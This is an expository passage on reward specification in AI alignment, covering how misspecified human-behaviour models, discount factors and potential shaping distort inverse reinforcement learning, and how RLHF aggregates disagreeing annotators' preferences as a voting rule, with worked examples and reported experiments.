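Developers can also infer rewards from what people do, without asking them to compare anything. This is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and it needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's rewards produce their actions. A common one is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to

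exp(β × Q),

where Q is the total reward that follows if the person takes that action and then acts as well as possible. A higher β means fewer mistakes. With two actions, this has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model.

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

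In tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, a small error in the model of human behavior can make the inferred reward very wrong. For any set of recorded actions, one can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes in every situation, but whose real reward differs from the inferred one by a squared error of more than half the largest possible. The recorded actions are also the ones this person is most likely to take, so the error does not come from an unlucky sample.

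The construction works because maximum likelihood, the usual method, uses only the recorded actions. Suppose a driver turned the wheel by 3.172 degrees. Hong and colleagues can change the assumed probabilities only in a tiny range around that angle. This barely affects the driver's overall behaviour, but it can completely alter which reward best explains that turn. Doing this for every recorded action makes the inferred reward badly wrong. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and think it unlikely to arise in practice.

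Their encouraging result is an upper limit on the error:

average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × D.

D measures how much the person's real behaviour differs from the model, averaged over the situations the person encounters. Halving D halves the limit on the squared error, which reduces the limit on the error itself by about 29%.

The limit requires both the real behaviour and the model to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, and c measures how strongly. Roughly, this means that as a reward rises, an action that has started to become less likely cannot become more likely again. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them choose vanilla. The constructed driver violates this condition because the probabilities of the recorded actions change abruptly. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem that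 violates it, so the condition can fail without an adversary.

Their experiments support the encouraging result. In small grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, they simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness or mistaken beliefs about how the controls work. Small errors in the behavioural model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward, and the same was true for a bias they derived from real people's play. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites separate experiments by Lawrence Chan and others in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors, but better models reduced those errors.

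Learning the behavioural model from the same data does not easily solve the problem. Skalse and Abate also cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that an algorithm that looks for the simplest combination of reward and behavioural model can arrive at badly wrong explanations.

### Potential shaping and the discount factor

Developers often choose the discount factor γ in a behavioural model arbitrarily. If a person with γ = 0.9 chooses 10 points now over 15 points in five steps, as in the earlier example, an observer who assumes γ = 0.95 would conclude that the later reward is worth less than 12.9 points to that person before discounting.

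That error is modest, but much larger ones are possible because many different reward functions produce the same behaviour. One way to generate them is potential shaping. A designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The person gains the discounted potential of each state they enter and loses the potential of each state they leave. Along a route, the gain from entering a state cancels the loss from leaving it. If the potentials are bounded and the process continues indefinitely, or if the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(starting state) remains. Every route from the same starting point therefore changes in value by the same amount, so the choice of best route is unaffected.

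This cancellation works only if the person discounts by the same γ as the shaping formula. The following example has the same structure as one in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). A traveller can go straight to work or stop at a café on the way. The traveller's real discount factor is 0.95, but the developer assumes 0.9. Suppose the developer has found a reward function that fits the traveller's behaviour and gives 10 points for the direct trip, 0 for reaching the café and 12 for going from there to work.

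1. At the assumed 0.9, the café route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 points, so it beats the direct trip.
2. Now give the café a potential of 100 and the other places zero. Reaching the café gains 0.9 × 100 = 90 points, and leaving it loses 100. The two parts of the café route now pay 90 and −88.
3. At 0.9, the café route is still worth 90 − 0.9 × 88 = 10.8 points. Both reward functions predict the same behaviour, so no amount of data can tell the developer which one is right.
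4. At the traveller's real discount factor of 0.95, the original function makes the café route worth 11.4 points, and the shaped one makes it worth 90 − 0.95 × 88 = 6.4. The shaped function now favours the direct trip.

A potential of x at the café changes the value of that route by (assumed γ − real γ) × x. If the two discount factors differ at all, a large enough x can reverse the ranking.

Boltzmann rationality and the assumption that people always act optimally both predict the same behaviour before and after potential shaping of the reward. Skalse and Abate expect this to be true of almost any behavioural model with ordinary exponential discounting.

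#### How the expected result changed

Skalse and Abate had proved earlier, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), that these models cannot guarantee the right optimal policies when the discount factor is wrong. They wrote that a nearly correct discount factor would "presumably" give similar policies, and left the question for later work.

Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper on sensitivity shows that a small error in the behavioural model does not guarantee a small error in the inferred reward. It uses a distance between reward functions that runs from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite order. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If a behavioural model is invariant to potential shaping, then with even a tiny error in the discount factor, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one.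 This holds in every environment where actions affect what happens next. The paper proves a similar result for errors in the assumed effects of actions.

This is a worst-case result. The smaller the error in the discount factor, the more extreme the reward function must be to reverse a choice. If the traveller's real discount factor were 0.901, the café's potential would have to exceed 812 points to reverse a choice between routes worth about 10 points. The theorem does not establish how often a learning algorithm would infer such a function.

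The inferred reward can also remain useful for imitation. If the developer keeps the wrong discount factor and the environment doesn't change, the reward still reproduces the traveller's usual route, because the developer chose it to fit that behaviour. Errors arise when someone treats the reward as a description of what the traveller wants and combines it with the correct discount factor.

Other parts of the behavioural model matter much less. A wrong β in the Boltzmann model only rescales the inferred rewards, so it does not change the ranking of policies. The 2023 paper also shows that a developer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will recover the right optimal policies from anyone who takes each action at least occasionally and the best ones most often, provided the rest of the model is correct.

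#### Why the two groups of researchers disagree

Hong and colleagues apply their upper limit to short-sighted people, whose discount factor is lower than the model assumes, and reach a much more hopeful conclusion. One reason is that they assume exactly one reward function fits the data best, which rules out equally good fits like the two in the café example. They accept that this assumption is strong, but treat the problem of several equally good rewards as separate from that of a wrong model. Skalse and Abate reply that the assumption fails in most real cases.

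The two groups also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the distance between the reward parameters, so a reward of 0.001 for turning left counts as very close to a reward of −0.001, though the two lead to opposite turns. Skalse and Abate's measure treats these rewards as opposites.

It also makes their own standard very demanding. They prove that under any behavioural model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, some pairs of nearly identical policies come from very different reward functions, so a slight error in the observed behaviour can lead to inferring the wrong reward function. The problem remains even if all rewards are required to have the same overall size.

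### Restricting the possible rewards

Developers can avoid some of these errors by ruling out strange reward functions in advance. In an extreme case from the 2023 paper, the reward function may reward only one transition, such as arriving at work. Potential shaping normally adds rewards to other transitions, so two different functions of this kind are never shaped versions of each other. Skalse and Abate say that a behavioural model may then still work with the wrong discount factor, because discounting no longer affects which policies are best.

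That explanation works when the result of each action is certain, since the best policy is then to reach the reward as soon as possible. It can fail when chance is involved. Suppose one route reaches the reward immediately half the time and otherwise never, while another always reaches it after five steps. The slower route is better only if γ⁵ is above one half, which means γ is above about 0.87.

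A looser restriction can also help. If the developer in the café example limits each reward to between −20 and 20 points, the café's potential can be at most about 22. Shaping can then lower the value of the café route by at most 1.1 points at the real discount factor, which is less than the route's lead of 1.4. Shaping could still reverse a closer choice, but with this limit in place, reducing the error in the discount factor would put fewer choices at risk.

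Any such restriction is another choice in the specification, and the inference can find the person's real reward function only if that function satisfies the restriction. If the traveller valued the café stop at 90 points, a limit of 20 would exclude the right answer.

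## Aggregating the preferences of people who disagree

Inverse reinforcement learning usually starts from one person's choices, whereas RLHF pools the choices of many people into a single reward model, which must give each answer one score even where those people want different things. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the usual methods treat disagreement as noise around a shared judgement. That is reasonable when annotators are all trying to spot a correct proof. When they differ in values or taste, the reward model acts as a voting rule, and two voting rules can pick different winners from the same votes.

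Suppose 100 annotators compare three answers to one prompt. Of these, 51 rank A first, B second and C third. The other 49 rank B first, C second and A third. The table shows how often the answer in each row beats the answer in each column.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| B | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% |

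A majority prefers A to each of the others, which makes A the Condorcet winner. The Borda count instead ranks options by their average win rate, and it puts B well ahead. But if the developer never collects answer C, which nobody ranks first, A beats B by 51% to 49% under both rules.

### Why Bradley–Terry training follows the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by their Borda counts. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. At the best fit, every answer a satisfies

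average over b of 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))) = average over b of P(a preferred to b).

The left side is the win rate the model predicts for a, and the right side is the win rate in the data, which is the Borda count. The left side increases with r(a), so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

In the example, the best-fitting scores are 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C. The model therefore predicts that B beats A 67% of the time, although only 49% of annotators prefer B. No set of scores could fit all three comparisons. Because A nearly ties with both B and C, all three scores would have to be nearly equal. But everyone prefers B to C, which requires a large gap between those two. The best fit is a compromise that places B above A and C below it.

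The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give each answer any score, and equally frequent comparisons of every pair. Halpern and colleagues give a version without the last assumption. In that version, an answer's Borda count is its chance of beating an answer drawn at random from the same source as the comparisons. For the 100 annotators, B then comes first whenever C makes up more than 2% of the answers drawn. The answers a developer samples for comparison, and how often each appears, are therefore part of the specification.

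Language models make this harder to control because they produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Ariel Procaccia and others that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, so that ten rewordings of C count for little more than one. The developer still has to define "close" and decide whether an answer like C belongs in the comparison.

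#### When the Borda order matches average value

Siththaranjan and colleagues also compared the Borda order with the order by average value, which a developer would get by asking people for numerical values and averaging them. The two orders agree if individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, except for some unusual distributions. When they agree, the training's implicit voting rule ranks answers as average value would.

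Ranking responses by average benefit and ranking them by comparisons won can give different results when a minority cares much more than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. To use invented numbers, if mentioning the grant makes 80% of users one point worse off and the other 20% twenty points better off, the average user gains 3.2 points. But the mention loses four out of five comparisons, so the reward model learns to avoid it.

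They then tested the theory on simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 was worth its own number. The rest were worth either twice their number or nothing, with equal probability, depending on something the model could not observe. Every option's average value therefore equalled its number, which made option 1 the best on average. But the learned scores closely followed the Borda count, which is 0.55 for both option 1 and option 0.45. Options just below 0.8 have the highest Borda count, at nearly 0.9.

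A further experiment used real comparisons from Anthropic, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The researchers trained one reward model on the helpfulness labels, one on the harmlessness labels and one on both, then tested them on pairs of replies, one harmful and one safe. The helpfulness model scored the harmful reply higher about half the time. The harmlessness model rarely did, but it was no better than chance at identifying which ordinary answers were helpful. The combined model scored the harmful reply higher in about a quarter of cases. When the researchers instead trained a model to predict a range of scores for each reply, and ranked replies by the bottom of that range, that share fell to about an eighth, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by two percentage points.

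### Arrow's theorem and strategic answers

Some sensitivity of this kind is unavoidable. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking and also meet these conditions:

- If everybody prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
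- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

The Borda count breaks the condition about pairs. Suppose the 49 annotators actually rank B first, A second and C last. Everyone then prefers both A and B to C, and A leads B by 75.5% to 74.5%. If the 49 move C above A, A's average drops to 51% and B wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The 49 could do this dishonestly to make B win, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators who understand the rule have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

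Deciding each pair by majority vote meets all three conditions but does not always produce a ranking. If a third of people rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) concludes that a developer who picks a training loss is also picking which conditions to give up.

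### How a linear reward can overrule everyone

The Borda count at least respects unanimity. When everyone prefers B to C, as here, B scores higher. Ge, Halpern and colleagues showed in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that this guarantee can fail when the reward model cannot score each answer independently. They studied linear rewards, which are weighted sums of an answer's features. This resembles a reward model that keeps a language model's internal representation fixed and trains only a final layer.

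Ge and colleagues studied whether training a reward on annotators' preferences meets two requirements. Pareto optimality requires that if every annotator prefers one answer to another, the learned ranking does too. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and a linear reward can produce that ranking, training must produce it. They proved that training with the Bradley–Terry loss, or essentially any other convex loss that penalises larger mistakes more, can fail both requirements, even with every annotator's complete ranking as data.

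Their proof builds a case in which everyone prefers the same one of two nearly identical options. This example has the same structure but uses two invented features, humour and detail, both measured relative to answer c. Answer c′ is almost identical to c, with 0.01 less humour and 0.005 more detail.

| | Weight on humour | Weight on detail | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Score of c′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
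| 60 annotators | 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 40 annotators | −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Fitted reward | 0.27 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0 | −0.003 |

Everyone prefers c′ to c, the 60 because it has more detail and the 40 because it has less humour. But the large differences between a, b and c determine almost the entire fit. In the full construction, a and b also have near-copies, which keeps the three balanced. The best compromise on those large differences puts a small positive weight on humour and none on detail, so c′, which has less humour, scores below c. Ranking c′ above c would barely reduce the loss, because the two answers are so similar that their scores are nearly equal either way. The result also breaks majority consistency, since a linear reward can produce the ranking of the 60.

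Replacing each pair's votes with the majority's choice before fitting a linear reward restores majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues proved that no linear rule that uses only majority choices is Pareto optimal. Such a rule treats a 51% majority like a unanimous one, so when a linear reward cannot satisfy every majority, the rule may violate a preference that everybody shares. Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that meets both requirements by ranking answers according to how many others they beat, while never reversing a unanimous preference. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) report in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that Hollender and Kraiczy later found that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can also meet both requirements.

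These results prove that a failure can happen. Ge and colleagues stress that they were not trying to outperform existing RLHF methods, and the unanimous preference in their construction is between two nearly identical answers. Halpern and colleagues add that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice, but they consider ignoring unanimity a serious fault because every standard voting rule respects it.

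### What other rules would choose

The table applies several alternatives to the 100 annotators. It ignores the penalty that normally keeps a trained model near its starting point.

| Rule | With C | Without C |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry on all labels (Borda) | B | A |
| Bradley–Terry on majority verdicts (Copeland) | A | A |
| Fewest disagreements (Kemeny) | A | A |
| Nash learning | A every time | A every time |
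| Population-proportional | A 51%, B 49% | A 51%, B 49% |
| Best for the worst-off group | Depends on strength of preference | Depends on strength of preference |

A data-cleaning step can switch the result from the Borda row to the Copeland row. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects take a majority vote on each pair and discard how the votes split. The reward model then ranks answers by how many others they beat, which is the Copeland rule, and A wins. Collecting only one label per pair gives a third result. If a different randomly chosen annotator labels each pair, B comes first 49% of the time and A 26%. In the remaining 25%, the labels form a cycle and all three answers tie.

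#### Changing the loss

An and colleagues kept the individual labels and changed the loss. One of their losses approximates the Copeland rule, and another approximates the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual preferences. With 100 annotators and three pairs, there are 300 preferences. The order A, B, C contradicts 98 of them, the order B, A, C contradicts 100, and the order B, C, A contradicts 102.

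The Kemeny-style loss differs from the Bradley–Terry loss in how it treats pairs that are already in the right order. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps rewarding a wider gap between B and C, since everyone prefers B, and this pulls B above A. The Kemeny-style loss levels off once a pair is clearly in the right order, so the unanimous preference stops affecting B's position relative to A. An and colleagues did not train a language model, but in simulations with five to nine options they found that Bradley–Terry often missed the Condorcet winner, while the Kemeny-style loss always chose it when there was one.

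#### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose answers people prefer to those of any other policy at least half the time. It does this without scores. In this example, always giving A meets the condition. When preferences form a cycle, no single answer meets it, so the method mixes answers. In the earlier case with three equal groups, it would give each answer a third of the time.

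A Condorcet winner still wins when other options are removed, so removing C cannot change the result. But if two of the 51 annotators who prefer A switch to the other ranking, B leads A by 51 to 49 and the policy changes from always choosing A to always choosing B. The Borda count is less sensitive to such switches, since B stays first until more than two-thirds of annotators rank A first, but its result depends on whether C is included.

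#### Proportional shares and the worst-off group

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object to giving everyone A when the groups are nearly equal. They propose giving each answer a probability close to the share of people who rank it first. Pairwise comparisons alone give only an upper limit on that share. If 49% of people prefer B to A, at most 49% can rank B first. The method takes each answer's lowest win rate against any rival, which is 0.51 for A, 0.49 for B and 0 for C, and sets the probabilities in proportion to these numbers. This recovers the true shares here, though not in every case. A group with share w also cannot raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by lying.

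A drawback of proportional representation is that some people's favourite will appear even when most users would prefer something else. Kim and colleagues proved that no rule can both guarantee every group a minimum fraction of its proportional share and always choose the Condorcet winner. Their method has a setting that moves gradually from one aim to the other.

A developer might instead try to do as well as possible for whichever group does worst, as Souradip Chakraborty and others proposed in 2024. This requires knowing who belongs to which group and how strongly each group prefers its answer. If the 51 like B almost as much as A, while the 49 can't stand A, then B is the better single answer. A is better if the 51 consider B useless and the 49 like A nearly as much as B. The choice doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups, so it would be the same with 99 people in one group and one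 in the other.

### Measured differences between trained policies

Kim and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, and also fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Their baseline for the language model was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has the same objective as RLHF but trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The win rate is measured against a random choice of film in the first experiment and against the model before fine-tuning in the second. To get the proportionality figure, they divided the probability of each group's favourite by the group's share of the population and took the lowest ratio, so 1 would be perfect.

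| Test | Method | Win rate | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Films | Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Films | Proportional | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Favourite colours | DPO | 85.7% | 0.00 |
| Favourite colours | Proportional | 61.6% | 0.09 |
| Answers differing in expertise | DPO | 77.0% | 0.13 |
| Answers differing in expertise | Proportional | 76.1% | 0.14 |
| Answers differing in style | DPO | 84.8% | 0.38 |
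| Answers differing in style | Proportional | 84.0% | 0.50 |

RLHF and Nash learning can disagree completely in theory, but their win rates on films differed by less than a percentage point. The proportional method had a much lower win rate on films and colours. The colour test was an extreme case, with 1,000 simulated people with randomly drawn tastes. On the more realistic questions about expertise and style, switching to the proportional method lowered the win rate by less than one percentage point. GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences and classified the answers in those two tests, and Kim and colleagues think classification errors may have hidden part of the effect.

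Neither column shows which policy is better, because methods that favour the majority are designed for a high win rate and Kim and colleagues' method is designed for proportionality. The rules also differed in how much a group could gain by misreporting its preferences. In the film test, misreporting raised the probability of the group's favourite by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 under Nash learning. Under the proportional method, at a setting close to full proportionality, the gain was below 0.1.

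### How much value a rule can lose

Comparisons show which answer people prefer, but give little information about how strongly they prefer it. Suppose the developer collects comparisons between only two answers, A and B, from 100 people. 51 of them value A at 0.5 and B at 0, while the other 49 value B at 1 and A at 0. B has nearly twice the average value of A (0.49 to about 0.26), but A wins more comparisons, so Bradley–Terry training and Nash learning both choose A.

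In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use a rule's distortion to measure how badly it can do. Distortion is the highest average value any policy could achieve divided by the average value of the policy the rule chose, in the worst case that fits the comparisons. They assume that values lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with each difference in value multiplied by a number η.

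A higher η means more consistent choices. At η = 10, a person who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one almost every time, and a person whose values differ by only 0.5 does so 99.3% of the time. Strong and moderate preferences therefore produce nearly identical data.

Halpern and colleagues report that, for large η and without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the worst-case distortion of RLHF is at least about η and at most on the order of η². For Nash learning it is at most about η/2, which is the best guarantee any rule can give when each annotator contributes one comparison. The Nash learning guarantee still holds with a penalty if the method is compared with policies that stay equally close to the starting model.

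Nash learning's worst-case loss is therefore at most about half that of RLHF. But A can still be the wrong choice for the 100 annotators. The 51 who prefer A might value it at 1 and B at 0.99, while the other 49 value B at 1 and A at 0. B's average value is then nearly 1, and A's is only 0.51. If people always pick the answer they like better, Nash learning would still choose A, while the Borda count would choose B.

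Asking each person for slightly more information can help more than changing the aggregation rule. With one comparison per person, a population that is indifferent between two answers produces the same data as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell such populations apart, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured. Response times may also indicate how strongly people feel.

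### Who is counted and how much

All of these rules take the annotators as given, but somebody recruits them and decides how much each one labels. When every comparison has the same weight in training, people who label more have more votes, so dividing up the work helps decide whose preferences count, though few developers would think of it that way. If each of the 51 labels twice as many comparisons as each of the 49, the 51 supply 67.5% of the labels, just over the two-thirds at which the Borda winner changes from B to A. If each of the 49 instead labels 5% more than each of the 51, the majority shifts from A to B.

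Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, make the weights explicit. They consider a developer who can afford human labels for only some comparisons and lets a language model guess the rest from each person's profile. The guesses are better for some people than for others. If Uᵢ measures how accurately the training labels represent person i, the developer chooses which labels to buy by maximising

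Σ wᵢ h(Uᵢ).

The weights wᵢ can favour a chosen group, such as a product's intended users, and the function h can favour people whose preferences the labels represent badly. At its extreme, h gives absolute priority to whoever is worst represented. Ding and colleagues proved that maximising average accuracy can leave a group very badly represented even when the budget could have met every group's minimum needs.

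In the experiments, which used simulated people, true labels were obtained for 20% of comparisons, with priority for a designated group and for badly represented people. The trained policies closed 75% to 86% of the average gap in preference prediction between training only on guesses and training only on true labels.

A developer can also avoid part of the problem by training several reward models or adapting one to each user, so that the 51 get A and the 49 get B. Halpern and colleagues warn that this could narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views. Either approach also doesn't help when people disagree about answers that affect others, such as whether to assist with a request that might harm someone.

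### The case for the compromise answer

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents it as self-evident that a learned ranking should agree with the majority. The example of the 100 annotators makes this less obvious, because 49 of them rank A last, while all of them rank B first or second. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over narrow majorities, which is attractive for a chatbot that gives similar answers to everyone. The classic criticism of the Borda count is that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

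The Borda count also uses information that majority rules discard. The 49 place C between B and A, while the 51 place A and B next to each other, which suggests that the 49 see a larger gap between the two. If each step in a ranking is worth one point, B averages 1.49 points per person and A averages 1.02.

The strength of this evidence depends on what C is. If C is a distinct answer with its own merits, its position is some evidence of how much the 49 dislike A. If C is a clumsy rewording of B, the 49 would rank it just below B however small the gap between B and A, and its only effect is to add an answer that B easily beats. The defence of the Borda count therefore works best when the sampled answers are varied, and a developer who relies on it has reason to check how the answers were sampled.

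### Applying voting theory to language models

Voting theorems usually concern a short list of separate candidates, but a language model can produce an almost unlimited number of overlapping answers. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) observes that most research connecting alignment with voting treats the options as unstructured. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that the classical guarantees typically cover worst cases and ignore which preferences are common in real data. Halpern and colleagues, who defend the approach, accept that a reward model, unlike an election, has to generalise from a few comparisons to new prompts, answers and people.

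Removing C makes the ideal policy switch from always giving B to always giving A only when RLHF has no penalty. Suppose A, B and C are equally likely before training. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy gives B 99.9% of the time when C is included. Without C, it gives A only 60% of the time, because the scores of A and B are so close. With β = 1 and without C, it gives A 51% of the time and B 49%, exactly the shares of annotators who prefer each.

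Even the number of distinct candidates depends on the reward model. Dong and colleagues point out that a model can score two answers differently only if its internal representation distinguishes them. If the representation did not distinguish B from C, the model would have to score them equally, and A would come first because it beats each of them 51 to 49. A more detailed representation that separated B from C would put B first, with the same annotators and labels.

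Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. The first comes from treating different answers as the same, and it shrinks as the model represents answers in more detail. The second comes from preferences that no set of scores can fit, such as cycles, and it tends to grow because a more detailed representation exposes more of them. In their tests on simulated data and three real datasets (jokes, sushi and chatbot answers), the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

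## How to measure specification sensitivity

A developer or agency can find out how much the choice of target matters by testing the alternatives before deploying any of them. This takes three steps.

1. List the specifications that the designers could defend, with a reason for each, before anyone sees which cases they select.
2. Train or score a model under each specification, keeping the cases, the inputs and the number of places the same.
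3. Compare the results: how many places go to different people, how the make-up of the selected group changes, and how much value each specification loses when judged by the others.

The list of targets has to come first, because designers who have already seen an awkward result can easily find a reason to leave out the target that produced it. The second step often takes little work, since many agencies already hold records of several possible labels.

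### Counting the people affected

Suppose a hospital has two places for five patients. It predicts each patient's cost and illness on a common scale, then combines them with a weight of w on cost and 1 − w on illness.

| Patient | Cost | Illness | Combined score | Gets a place if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 + 0.5w | always |
| Q | 2.0 | 0 | 2w | w is above 0.65 |
| R | 0 | 2.0 | 2 − 2w | w is below 0.35 |
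| S | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | w is between 0.35 and 0.65 |
| T | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | never |

Watson-Daniels and colleagues call P and T stable, because the choice of weights cannot change what happens to them. The other three patients are ambiguous. Multi-target ambiguity is the share of ambiguous cases, here three out of five, or 60%. In general, it equals

(1/n) Σ max |Top(i, α) − Top(i, α′)|,

where Top(i, α) is 1 if case i is among the top k under the weights α and 0 otherwise, and the maximum covers every pair of weightings α and α′.

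A hospital that compared only the ranking by cost with the ranking by illness would have overlooked patient S, who gets a place only under a mixture of the two. So designers have to search all the weights. With two targets, they can calculate the weights at which any two patients' scores cross. With three or more, a grid of trial weights can miss a narrow region in which somebody's result changes. Watson-Daniels and colleagues instead use an integer program, a type of optimisation in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. For each patient, the program finds the weights that give the best and worst possible ranks, using yes-or-no variables to record which other patients rank higher. The patient is ambiguous if the best rank earns a place and the worst does not. Many patients need no search, because if at least k others have higher predictions on every target, no weighting can bring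 a patient into the top k.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues define top-k ambiguity to measure how much equally accurate models of a single label disagree. They take the best-fitting model and every other model whose error is within a small tolerance of the best model's error, then count the cases that at least one of these models would move across the cutoff.

They applied both measures to the synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team released. Within a single target, ambiguity levelled off at just above 1% for chronic conditions and slightly above 2% for total cost. It was nearly 5% across the three targets. The choice of target therefore seems to matter more than the choice between models that predict the same target about equally well.

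The size of the difference is less certain. Watson-Daniels and colleagues describe the single-target figures as shares of the selected patients, but their formula for the multi-target figure divides by all patients. The denominator matters a lot in practice. If a hospital selects 3% of its patients and 5% of all patients are ambiguous, the number of patients whose selection depends on the weights is larger than the number of places. The study also used linear models and only some of the patients and inputs.

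Stable cases, which have the same outcome under every weighting, are more reassuring. When the hospital selected the top 10%, more than half of the selected patients were stable, and this share grew quickly with the number of places. A stable patient who is not selected cannot complain that another acceptable target would have helped. Watson-Daniels and colleagues suggest that if very few selected cases are stable, an agency may need to think harder about which model to use, or whether to use one.

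### Measuring changes in group composition

The number of people who change places does not show whether one group gains at another's expense. In the synthetic hospital data, Watson-Daniels and colleagues found the same pattern as Obermeyer's team. Switching labels generally made a difference of less than 5 percentage points to the shares of costs and illness captured, but more than 10 points to the Black share of the top 3%.

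A similar integer program finds the weights that give a particular group the most or the fewest places. In the hospital data, the weights that selected the most Black patients were 5% on total cost, 95% on chronic conditions and 0% on avoidable cost. This is almost the same as using chronic conditions alone, so comparing the three targets individually would have revealed most of the possible change. Such a comparison can miss more in other data. When Watson-Daniels and colleagues altered the data so that one target favoured young patients, another favoured old ones, and most of the protected group were middle-aged, a mixture of the targets selected more of that group than either target alone.

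### Calculating what each target loses by the other

Two lists can have few names in common and still be about equally good. To check whether they are, designers can score every list by every target and calculate the regret, which is the value lost, as measured by one target, when the list is chosen using another. The tax study allows this comparison because Elzayn and colleagues report what audits of Earned Income Tax Credit claimants would find under both targets. The number of audits is the same throughout, and the dollar figures are averages per audit.

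| What the audits find | Chosen by total underreporting | Chosen by overclaimed credits | Loss from using the other target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total underreporting, lists based on predictions | $10,164 | $5,952 | 41% |
| Overclaimed credits, lists based on predictions | $2,174 | $5,144 | 58% |
| Total underreporting, lists based on actual errors | $22,578 | $9,595 | 58% |
| Overclaimed credits, lists based on actual errors | $3,909 | $8,191 | 52% |

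Neither target is a good substitute for the other. An agency that cares about all unpaid tax but ranks on predicted credits loses 41% of what it could have found, and one that cares about credits but ranks on predicted total underreporting loses 58%. Even an agency that knew every error in advance would lose more than half by ranking on the wrong target (last two rows), so better predictions would not remove the conflict.

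Prediction errors are still expensive. Perfect knowledge would raise the total underreporting found per audit from $10,164 to $22,578, a gain about three times the $4,212 lost by switching to predicted credits. For overclaimed credits, prediction errors and the wrong target each cost about $3,000.

Depending on the unit they use, designers can miss most of the regret. Auditors would find some overclaimed credit on 85.5% of the returns chosen by predicted credits and on 81.8% of those chosen by predicted total underreporting. Using total underreporting, the wrong target, therefore loses only 4% when regret is measured by the number of audits that find an overclaim, but 58% when it is measured in dollars. The table also omits the cost per audit, which is about ten times as high under the total-underreporting target, so an agency with a fixed budget would need a different table.

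### Distances between reward functions

Developers can make the same kind of table for reward functions by training a policy on each one and scoring every policy by every reward. This takes a lot of computation, and the results can be misleading. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who likes state A best, then B, then C. If the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, a robot trained on it will still go to A, so the test won't reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the robot will go to C, the user's last choice. A good reward can also fail the test because the training went badly.

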